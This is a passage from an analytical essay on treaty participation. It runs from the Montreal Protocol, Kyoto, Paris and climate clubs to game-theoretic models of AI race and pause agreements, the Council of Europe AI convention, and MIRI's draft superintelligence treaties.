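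Free riding is probably a minor concern for this treaty. It creates a procedure for setting up protected areas and requires environmental impact assessments, but most of its eventual costs depend on later decisions. Only parties can vote on those decisions, starting at the first conference in January 2027, so a government gains influence by joining. Ceremony also influences ratification. Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries submitted their ratifications during the week of the United Nations General Assembly.

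Paris and Kyoto gained many members after reaching their thresholds, though most of Kyoto's later members had no binding targets. This contradicts the prediction that membership will match the threshold, but only for treaties in which the extra members give up little. The prediction might still hold if each new member had to make expensive emissions cuts.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally remains in force even if its membership later falls below the threshold for entry into force. A country whose ratification was needed to reach that threshold therefore can't normally end the treaty by withdrawing.

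### What made the Montreal Protocol nearly universal

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It is the main example behind the claim that trade penalties can sustain a deep agreement that includes almost every country. The treaty took effect in 1989 after meeting a threshold of 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. According to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, 151 more countries have joined since then, and members amended the treaty 19 times between 1990 and 2018 to cover more chemicals.

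The Montreal Protocol requires members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Barrett argues that the threat of trade sanctions deterred countries from staying out, and that they believed the threat because members worried that CFC production would move to non-members (leakage). The treaty also allowed wider restrictions on products made with the chemicals, but members never had to use them.

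The same threat helped with compliance. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties threatened, mostly by implication, to restrict its trade, and this worked. Barrett treats this as support for his view that a penalty strong enough to keep a country in a treaty can also make it comply.

A different explanation is that countries joined because CFCs were cheap to replace. Some companies that had lobbied against the protocol later developed profitable substitutes, and by the early 1990s they were campaigning for stricter limits that would enlarge their market. American officials also estimated that cutting CFC use would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. A country in that position has little reason to free ride, so others don't need to threaten it into joining.

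The timing of ratifications gives Barrett some support. A 2016 study by Ulrich Wagner, which Bellelli and colleagues summarize, found that countries ratified the protocol sooner when others had done so. On average, this shortened the time to ratification by 12 percent, or 208 days, and trade and economic dependence seemed to be the strongest reason. But waiting seven more months is much less serious than refusing to join. The study also can't show how countries would have behaved without the trade ban, since the ban applied to all of them. Kurt Beron and colleagues dispute that the trade provisions made joining more attractive, and find that countries had only weak incentives to free ride.

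The two explanations probably apply to different countries. Cheap substitutes can explain the support of the United States and other rich producers. A small country that imported its CFCs had more to fear from the ban, because staying out could cut off its supply before it had replaced its refrigerators. China and India could make their own CFCs and had large home markets, so the ban threatened them less. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries.

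Barrett argues that these payments moved the free-rider problem instead of solving it. The rich countries were already willing to cut their own emissions, but it became harder to get each of them to pay its share of the cost of cuts elsewhere.

Cheap substitutes also made the penalty more effective. In the ten-country example, holding a coalition together takes a larger penalty when each member contributes more, and replacing CFCs cost far less than replacing fossil fuels. Montreal therefore shows that a trade penalty and a fund can accompany nearly universal membership when cuts are cheap, but it is much weaker evidence that similar penalties would hold together a climate treaty that requires expensive cuts.

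The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the protocol combines a penalty with a threshold. It limits the use of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, and needed 20 ratifications to take effect. Its ban on trade with non-members was to begin in 2033, and only if at least 70 countries had ratified. Members would therefore not have to start a trade conflict while their group was still small, which is the danger in Hagen and Schneider's model. More than 150 countries had joined by 2025, eight years before the ban was due to begin, so it can't have been their only reason for joining.

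### Trade restrictions in other treaties

Studying many treaties together reduces the risk of generalizing from one unusual success. In the study of 647 agreements, each additional clause restricting trade was associated with about 15 percent more countries joining after the agreement entered into force. Clauses that made trade easier had no clear effect.

Part of this link may exist because large economies write trade restrictions into treaties more often and also attract more members for other reasons. When the researchers controlled for the combined size of the founding members' economies, the estimated effect of trade restrictions fell by more than a third and the evidence for it weakened.

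Eric Neumayer compared six treaties across 175 countries. How much a country traded helped to explain whether it joined the three treaties that restrict trade (Montreal, the convention on endangered species and a convention on hazardous chemicals). It didn't help to explain membership of the other three, including Kyoto. If trade made countries more cooperative in general, it should have mattered for all six.

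The convention on Atlantic tuna is a clearer case of outsiders responding to a penalty. Its members restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The owners of those ships pressed their governments to act, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and joined. The restrictions applied to a single product whose sellers badly needed the members' markets.

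Morin and colleagues asked whether environmental treaties give their members a trading advantage, as a club would. They identified 48 kinds of trade clause in 2,097 agreements and compared trade among members with trade between members and outsiders. Clauses that made trade easier were associated with relatively more trade among members, but clauses that restricted trade were not.

This is a problem for the theory, because the clauses that seem to attract new members are not the ones that seem to benefit existing members. One possible explanation is that a ban on trade in a few chemicals or endangered animals is too small to notice in a country's total trade, though it matters a great deal to the firms concerned. Another is that when the threat of a ban persuades every country to join, members have no outsiders to impose it on, so researchers find no lost trade to measure.

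### Kyoto's narrow commitments and Paris's broad ones

A good compliance record can be misleading, as Kyoto's was. Every country that stayed to the end of the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, met its target, though some did so by buying credits from others. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later without penalty. Its departure kept the treaty's compliance record clean. This supports Barrett's argument that a treaty can't force a member to comply if it can't stop that member from leaving.

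Participation then shrank. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting the second-period targets needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. By then the European Union had been working towards its target for eight years, whereas countries in the simplest threshold models wait for a treaty to bind them before they make costly cuts. European governments had already passed domestic laws that would have been hard to justify abandoning.

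Some evidence suggests that Kyoto also caused leakage. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that it reduced the exports of countries with targets by around 10 percent, most of all in energy-intensive industries. They also found that the carbon emitted in making these countries' imports rose by 8 percent. Bellelli and colleagues suspect the export estimate is too high, because China's exports grew from $250 billion to $1,250 billion between 2001 and 2007 as manufacturing shifted there for many reasons other than Kyoto.

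The Paris Agreement drew in almost every country by dropping the binding emissions targets that made Kyoto expensive to join. Each government must submit a pledge and report on its progress, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to meet its pledge. Models of shallow agreements predict this exchange of depth for participation. They don't predict how good the exchange will be for the climate, which depends on whether governments strengthen their pledges.

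When the United States first left the Paris Agreement, in November 2020, no other country followed. This contradicts Chander and Tulkens' assumption that one departure makes all cooperation collapse. The basic model's assumption that the rest will stay was more accurate. However, most members had little to gain by leaving an agreement that let them choose their own targets.

Farsighted stability is much harder to test, because outsiders can't observe whether a government that stays in an agreement expects that others would leave if it left.

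### Climate clubs in practice

Governments have begun to build groups with some features of a climate club, but none matches the version that Nordhaus proposed.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it requires | Penalty on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's carbon border charge | The EU's 27 members; a few neighbours with linked carbon markets are exempt | EU producers pay a carbon price | A charge on some imports, reduced by any carbon price paid abroad |
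| Climate Club begun by the G7 | 36 members at its full launch in December 2023 | Cooperation on cutting industrial emissions, with no common carbon price | None |
| Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets | Brazil, China, the EU and others, from November 2025 | Work on making carbon markets compatible, with no common carbon price | None |

In 2022, Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, promoted the Climate Club among the G7. Its members discuss standards for low-carbon steel and cement and help developing countries find technical and financial support. Brazil launched a carbon market coalition at the COP30 climate summit in Belém, where governments agreed to compare how they measure emissions and design their markets.

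Both groups found members easily and require very little of them. In the theory, a country has no reason to stay out of a group that places no burden on it, so the groups' growth doesn't show that a demanding club could attract the same countries. The groups might still make such a club easier to build later, since members need comparable measures of emissions before they can agree on a common price.

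The EU's border charge is the only one of the three that makes outsiders pay. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed the charge on goods brought in since January 2026, and sales of the certificates they need are due to start in 2027. The charge starts low and rises until 2034 as the EU phases out free emissions permits for its own producers.

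The charge gives other countries a reason to price carbon without requiring them to join anything. Suppose a country's exports to the EU caused 10 million tonnes of emissions and the full charge is €70 a tonne. The EU would collect €700 million. If the exporting country sets its own price of €70, the same companies pay the same amount, but their own government keeps the money. A price on exporting industries alone would secure this gain.

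Several countries have expanded carbon pricing since the EU adopted its carbon border charge in 2023. Turkey, whose largest export market is the EU, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market. Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market in 2024, India has been developing one, and China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Britain planned its own border charge for 2027.

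Turkey is the country most likely to have acted because of the EU's carbon border charge. China opened its national carbon market in 2021, before the EU adopted the charge, and Brazil had debated its law for years. The charge may have changed the timing of these policies or the industries they cover, but nobody can observe what the governments would have done without it.

Some outsiders have objected instead of adapting. India has criticized the charge as unfair to developing countries, and Russia began a dispute against it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. Neither response is the full tariff retaliation in Hagen and Schneider's model, though the charge was still small and covered only a few industries. No group of countries has yet tried a uniform tariff on all exports from climate free riders, so the strongest penalty in the theory is untested.

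## Game models of agreements to restrict AI

Researchers have no comparable treaty record for agreements to restrict artificial intelligence (AI), so they rely on game models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The models concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly all such work.

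### How AI restraint differs from emissions cuts

Building AGI first, unlike burning more coal, might give a country power over its neighbours through stronger weapons, new markets and influence over technical standards. A government may therefore refuse to limit its AI development for fear that a rival will win, even if restraint would cost it little money.

Climate change and AI also differ in how much harm one country can cause. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, so a country that keeps emitting undoes only part of what the others achieve. But one developer that loses control of a powerful AI system could harm every country, including those that had stopped development. Safety from such an accident resembles the weakest-link goods described earlier, such as eradicating a disease, except that the country that does the least to prevent an accident may also win a prize.

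Secret violations also matter more for AI than for climate. A government that hides a year of coal burning saves some money and barely changes the climate, while one that hides a year of AI development might gain a lead that its rivals can't reverse. Barrett's view that securing participation also secures compliance therefore applies less well to AI, and in some models the main difficulty is detecting violations in time.

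### A race that rewards cutting corners

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

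Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering its safety level slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it does win. With n teams, these effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

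More information can make the race more dangerous. In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. The teams can't sign an agreement, so the model describes only the race that an agreement would have to prevent.

### When restraint can be stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the added danger. Let x be a country's chance of finishing first if it keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by

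(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, this gain is 20. With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The result is a Prisoners' Dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each by holding back.

If the shared cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But if its rival accelerates, a country bears the cost whatever it does. It then gets 30 by accelerating too and 10 by holding back, so mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a game of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

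Repeated play helps less than it does with emissions, because the game ends when someone builds AGI. In the example with a shared cost of 10, both countries could threaten to accelerate for good if either one does. A country that accelerates first can then expect 70 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 50 if it arrives later. Keeping to the baseline pace yields 60, so the country does so only if AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving before the rival responds. The threat therefore stops working when AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues also include the returns from less advanced AI along the way, which help cooperation if countries earn more from it when both hold back.

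### A moratorium between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses, and its choice depends on four quantities:

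- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, when second place is as good as first, to 1, when the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, σ, which makes a lead count for less.

A state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Losing control lowers each state's payoff by C. One state still wins when both pause, so this moratorium is closer to slow, careful development than to a lasting halt.

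Consider two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. Racing alone therefore pays

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

while pausing together pays 0.5. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if C is more than 1.59. If its rival races, pausing pays 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C and racing pays 0.425 − 0.15C. It then pauses only if C is more than 8.86, which means that losing control would be almost nine times as bad as a safe win would be good.

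| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. It has little to gain by racing, so once C exceeds 1.35 it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, so it pauses only if C exceeds 3.56. When C is between these two values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

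A clear lead raises the minimum cost at which a mutual pause is possible from 1.59 to 3.56. Above 3.56, a mutual pause is then the only stable outcome, whereas equal states could still end up racing at any cost below 8.86.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. For equal states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ lowers the first threshold to 0.76 and the second from 8.86 to 2.16, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

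The 15 percent risk comes from surveys in which researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from AI. These surveys did not measure how much riskier racing is than pausing. With a risk of 5 percent, the first threshold would be 2.93, so losing control would have to be nearly twice as bad before a mutual pause could hold.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new government safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. This evidence shows growing concern, but it can't establish whether any government puts the cost at 1, 3 or 10 times the value of winning.

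### Restraint without an agreement

The risk of disaster can sometimes slow a race even if the rivals never negotiate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the most capable system is too advanced for the available safety measures, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5 percent a year.

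Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last. If companies can hide new capabilities for a time, keeping pace is harder to sustain, because one company can build a larger lead before the other responds. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

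*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in a single-round game between the United States and China, the dominant outcome is for both to sabotage each other's progress, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

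### How much a country gains by breaking an agreement first

The design of an agreement can change how tempting it is to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how their owners had used them, or block forbidden uses. In their model of two states or blocs, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning a race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first side to defect wins if it doesn't, the agreement is stable when

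U × (1 − d) × q < 1.

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement holds as long as the first side to defect would have less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead, that limit falls to 56 percent. If the chance of catastrophe also rises to one third, the limit becomes 75 percent.

In a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they do but don't prevent violations. Either side could break the rules at any time, but its rival would find out and respond quickly, so the first to defect might have little more than a 50 percent chance of winning. Chips with built-in rules make violations harder. But if one side secretly found a way around the rules, it could build a bigger lead, because its rival's chips would still enforce them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases.

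An agreement that relies on verification could suddenly collapse into a very dangerous race if both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips. Verification would also fail if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible at present.

Persuading the country leading the race to join an agreement can be harder than keeping it in one. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.08 by racing and 1 by joining. The laggard could persuade it to join by offering concessions, much as countries in the climate models pay others to join. The leader would also join without concessions if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 percent.

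Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, defecting would be less risky, and the agreement would hold only if the first to defect had less than a 68 percent chance of winning.

### A response window that shrinks

How much a cheater can gain also depends on how fast a secret programme could catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this for a follower six months behind the leader, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The follower makes about 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up knowledge from the leader, and the rest through its own research. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

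If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But their computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it advances. After a one-year pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after a two-year pause in 5.7 months. This catch-up time sets the response window, the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain is decisive.

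In Gan's game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances and its rival doesn't respond in time, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other 0.6. Inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, at a cost to each country of 27m. If they find it within the response window of w months, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets 1.0. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

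3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so a shorter response window w needs more monitoring m. But no country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
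|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, so they would rather race.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much monitoring, and a window of 3.45 months is long enough. The agreement then remains supportable through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, the follower can no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even at the start.

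Other terms also change how long the agreement is supportable. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a violation, the agreement is supportable only through month 14.8. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends this to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Gan's test case is a proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years, which would make cheap monitoring and a fast response essential.

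The minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating still leaves a secret programme with a 68 percent chance of escaping discovery until it is too late. This is enough to deter because cheating is no better on average than complying. A government that wanted a smaller chance of being overtaken would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile sooner.

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, even with monitoring. A country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each country must still expect the other to cooperate.

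Greater danger can also weaken the agreement. Gan repeated the calculation using the scenario's estimate that a race would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of pausing, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. The climate models also have problems with threats that aren't credible, but here carrying out the threat could destroy the country that made it.

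Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement unless monitoring gets cheaper. If the two are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and the result depends on how large a decisive lead is. No agreement is supportable at the original monitoring cost if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but an agreement can last through month 12.4 if 12 months is needed.

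The dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although in the simulation a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final capability level first. The general result is more secure, because in every case that starts with a response window, growing computing power shortens it.

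### What two-player models leave out

Unlike the climate club simulations, these models have no data for their main quantities, which are how much a government would value winning an AI race and how much it fears losing control. The models can show what would make an agreement easier, such as faster detection or a smaller prize for winning, but not whether real governments are above or below the thresholds.

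Existing models may make the wrong assumption about the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, criticizes them for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races and points out that AI developers could also share safety tests or agree to distribute very large profits. In most of the models above, a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier.

Like the climate models, most of the models of rival states treat each government as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Companies also have their own interests, so a government that signed a pause that served the whole country could face opposition from the firms that expected to win the race.

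For treaty design, the largest omission is any country beyond the two players. With two countries, each is pivotal, because there is no agreement if either refuses. Even the basic emissions model allows two countries to cooperate fully, since it supports coalitions of up to three. The free riding that breaks up larger coalitions requires at least one more country, which could stay out while the others continued to cooperate. Treating each player as a bloc, as Aarne and Petrie allow, doesn't remove the problem, because the members of each bloc would also have to agree among themselves.

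Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two players by arguing that the computing facilities and talent needed for superintelligence are immensely concentrated. This simplification is reasonable for a short pause, when no third country could reach the frontier in time, but weaker for a long one. On Gan's figures, a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader in a year. A third country with the same abilities could therefore overtake both members of a two-country agreement without breaking any promise.

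Roussel and colleagues accept that more states may build the necessary capacity, and expect that with more players a pause would be rational under fewer conditions. They base this on Armstrong and colleagues, who found that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be highly capable and so has less need to cut corners.

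*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also extends a race game to more than two players, but the players are companies, and each company's risky choices raise only its own risk, not everyone's. Neither of these larger games lets some players form an agreement while others stay out, so neither can predict how many countries would have to join one.

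## Participation rules in AI treaties and proposals

Drafters of an AI treaty must settle questions that the two-player models leave out, such as which countries must join before it binds anyone and what members may do to countries that do not. Governments have so far opened one binding treaty on AI for signature, and private groups have proposed others that would go much further.

### A binding treaty with one ratification

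The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

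The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 23 October, the convention couldn't have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

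Some websites report that the Council of Europe's AI treaty took effect on 1 November 2025. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), for example, lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. None of the three had ratified it, and France hasn't signed in its own right.

The threshold is low enough for the EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay to start the treaty by themselves. This would be strange for a treaty with expensive obligations, because early members would have little protection if others stayed out. But as with other human rights treaties, a government that promises to let people challenge decisions made by AI loses little when others don't make the same promise. The low threshold therefore fits a shallow treaty, but by itself it is weak evidence that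 the treaty is shallow, because the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime has the same rule.

The convention's exemptions are stronger evidence. It does not cover national defence, governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly leaves out research on AI systems that are not yet in use. Each government also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". An agreement to restrict advanced AI would have to cover most of what these exemptions leave out.

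Negotiators knowingly traded depth for participation. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the European Commission and many EU governments preferred wide membership to an ambitious text. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules for public bodies but not for private companies in general. The EU could be flexible because its own AI Act already went further. When it ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to companies through the AI Act, so the convention requires almost nothing new of the EU, which is its only party.

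American negotiators did want one demanding term, the coverage of national security. According to Hoxtell, they argued for it partly so that countries that disregard human rights, such as China, couldn't join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU had no mandate to negotiate on this, and the national security exemption stayed. Some negotiators here wanted a term that would keep certain countries out, whereas the models of participation assume that negotiators want more members.

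Outsiders face no penalty, and the convention encourages parties to help them join. But a country that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention takes effect, by invitation and with the consent of every party. Any party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

The AI convention had one ratification after two years, despite its modest terms. Modest terms may have helped the Paris Agreement get ratified quickly, but governments have little reason either to refuse such a treaty or to hurry.

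### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published two far more demanding drafts in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, shares power among more countries.

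Both drafts ban training any AI model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers were using for some near-frontier models in August 2025. Countries would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities, and some AI research would become illegal.

The drafts differ mainly in who would be in charge.

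| | US–China agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China, which could add others | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Amendments | Council members must all agree; other countries have no vote | Fail if any party objects |
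| Who pays | Council members | All parties |

Under the US–China agreement, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and see all the data that inspectors collect. Under the draft treaty, neither country could veto inspections, and a majority of other powers could outvote either one.

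Scher and colleagues argue that giving two countries control reflects where AI is developed and would allow the rules to change quickly. It could also discourage others from joining. Parties to the High Seas Treaty gain a vote on later decisions, but a country that joined the US–China agreement would have no vote on amendments that might bind it.

Taiwan poses a separate problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without becoming a party. It already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

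### When the MIRI drafts would take effect

The draft treaty has no minimum participation threshold and no clause on when it enters into force. The US–China agreement also has no entry-into-force clause in its articles on purpose, institutions, amendment and duration, where one would normally appear. This gap is important because both drafts give countries 120 days from entry into force to register their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

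Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't specify otherwise takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented. This default would let either the United States or China block a treaty that only they negotiated. It would also let any one state block a treaty negotiated by a hundred.

The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, might want more countries to join before they bind themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules worldwide, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A threshold that named the countries with the most chips and the key chip factories would give both leaders some protection, but it would also give each named country a veto.

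Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to draw in nearly all other countries. They also outline a gradual route, in which the two countries would begin with a joint declaration and shared information, then notify each other of large training runs, and later test ways to verify limits. They would conclude a formal agreement only after these steps. Each government could then see how the other behaved before giving up anything valuable, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

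### Denying chips to outsiders

Members of an AI treaty could pressure outsiders by denying them chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that very few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If China, the United States and its close allies all belonged to the coalition, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out.

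Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. For most countries, losing access to these products would be far worse than the tariffs of a few percent that Nordhaus studied. The members' own chip companies would also lose many customers, so the threat would be most credible when few countries remained outside.

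The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also ban imports of AI services from non-members and, if necessary, impose wider sanctions. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. Monitoring non-members costs the most at the start, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. The team expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for this stage, which would give smaller countries less reason to delay joining.

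These penalties could bring in most countries, but not the two founders. Like the simulations of climate clubs that start with committed members, the plan assumes the most important governments have already decided to join.

If other measures failed, both drafts would let members sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that seemed to be developing superintelligence, including those of non-members. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but under the Vienna Convention a treaty can't bind a non-member to that promise without its consent. The drafts rely on a reading of the right of self-defence that allows pre-emptive action. A country that joined under an unlawful threat of force could argue that its consent was void.

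### Leaving the agreement

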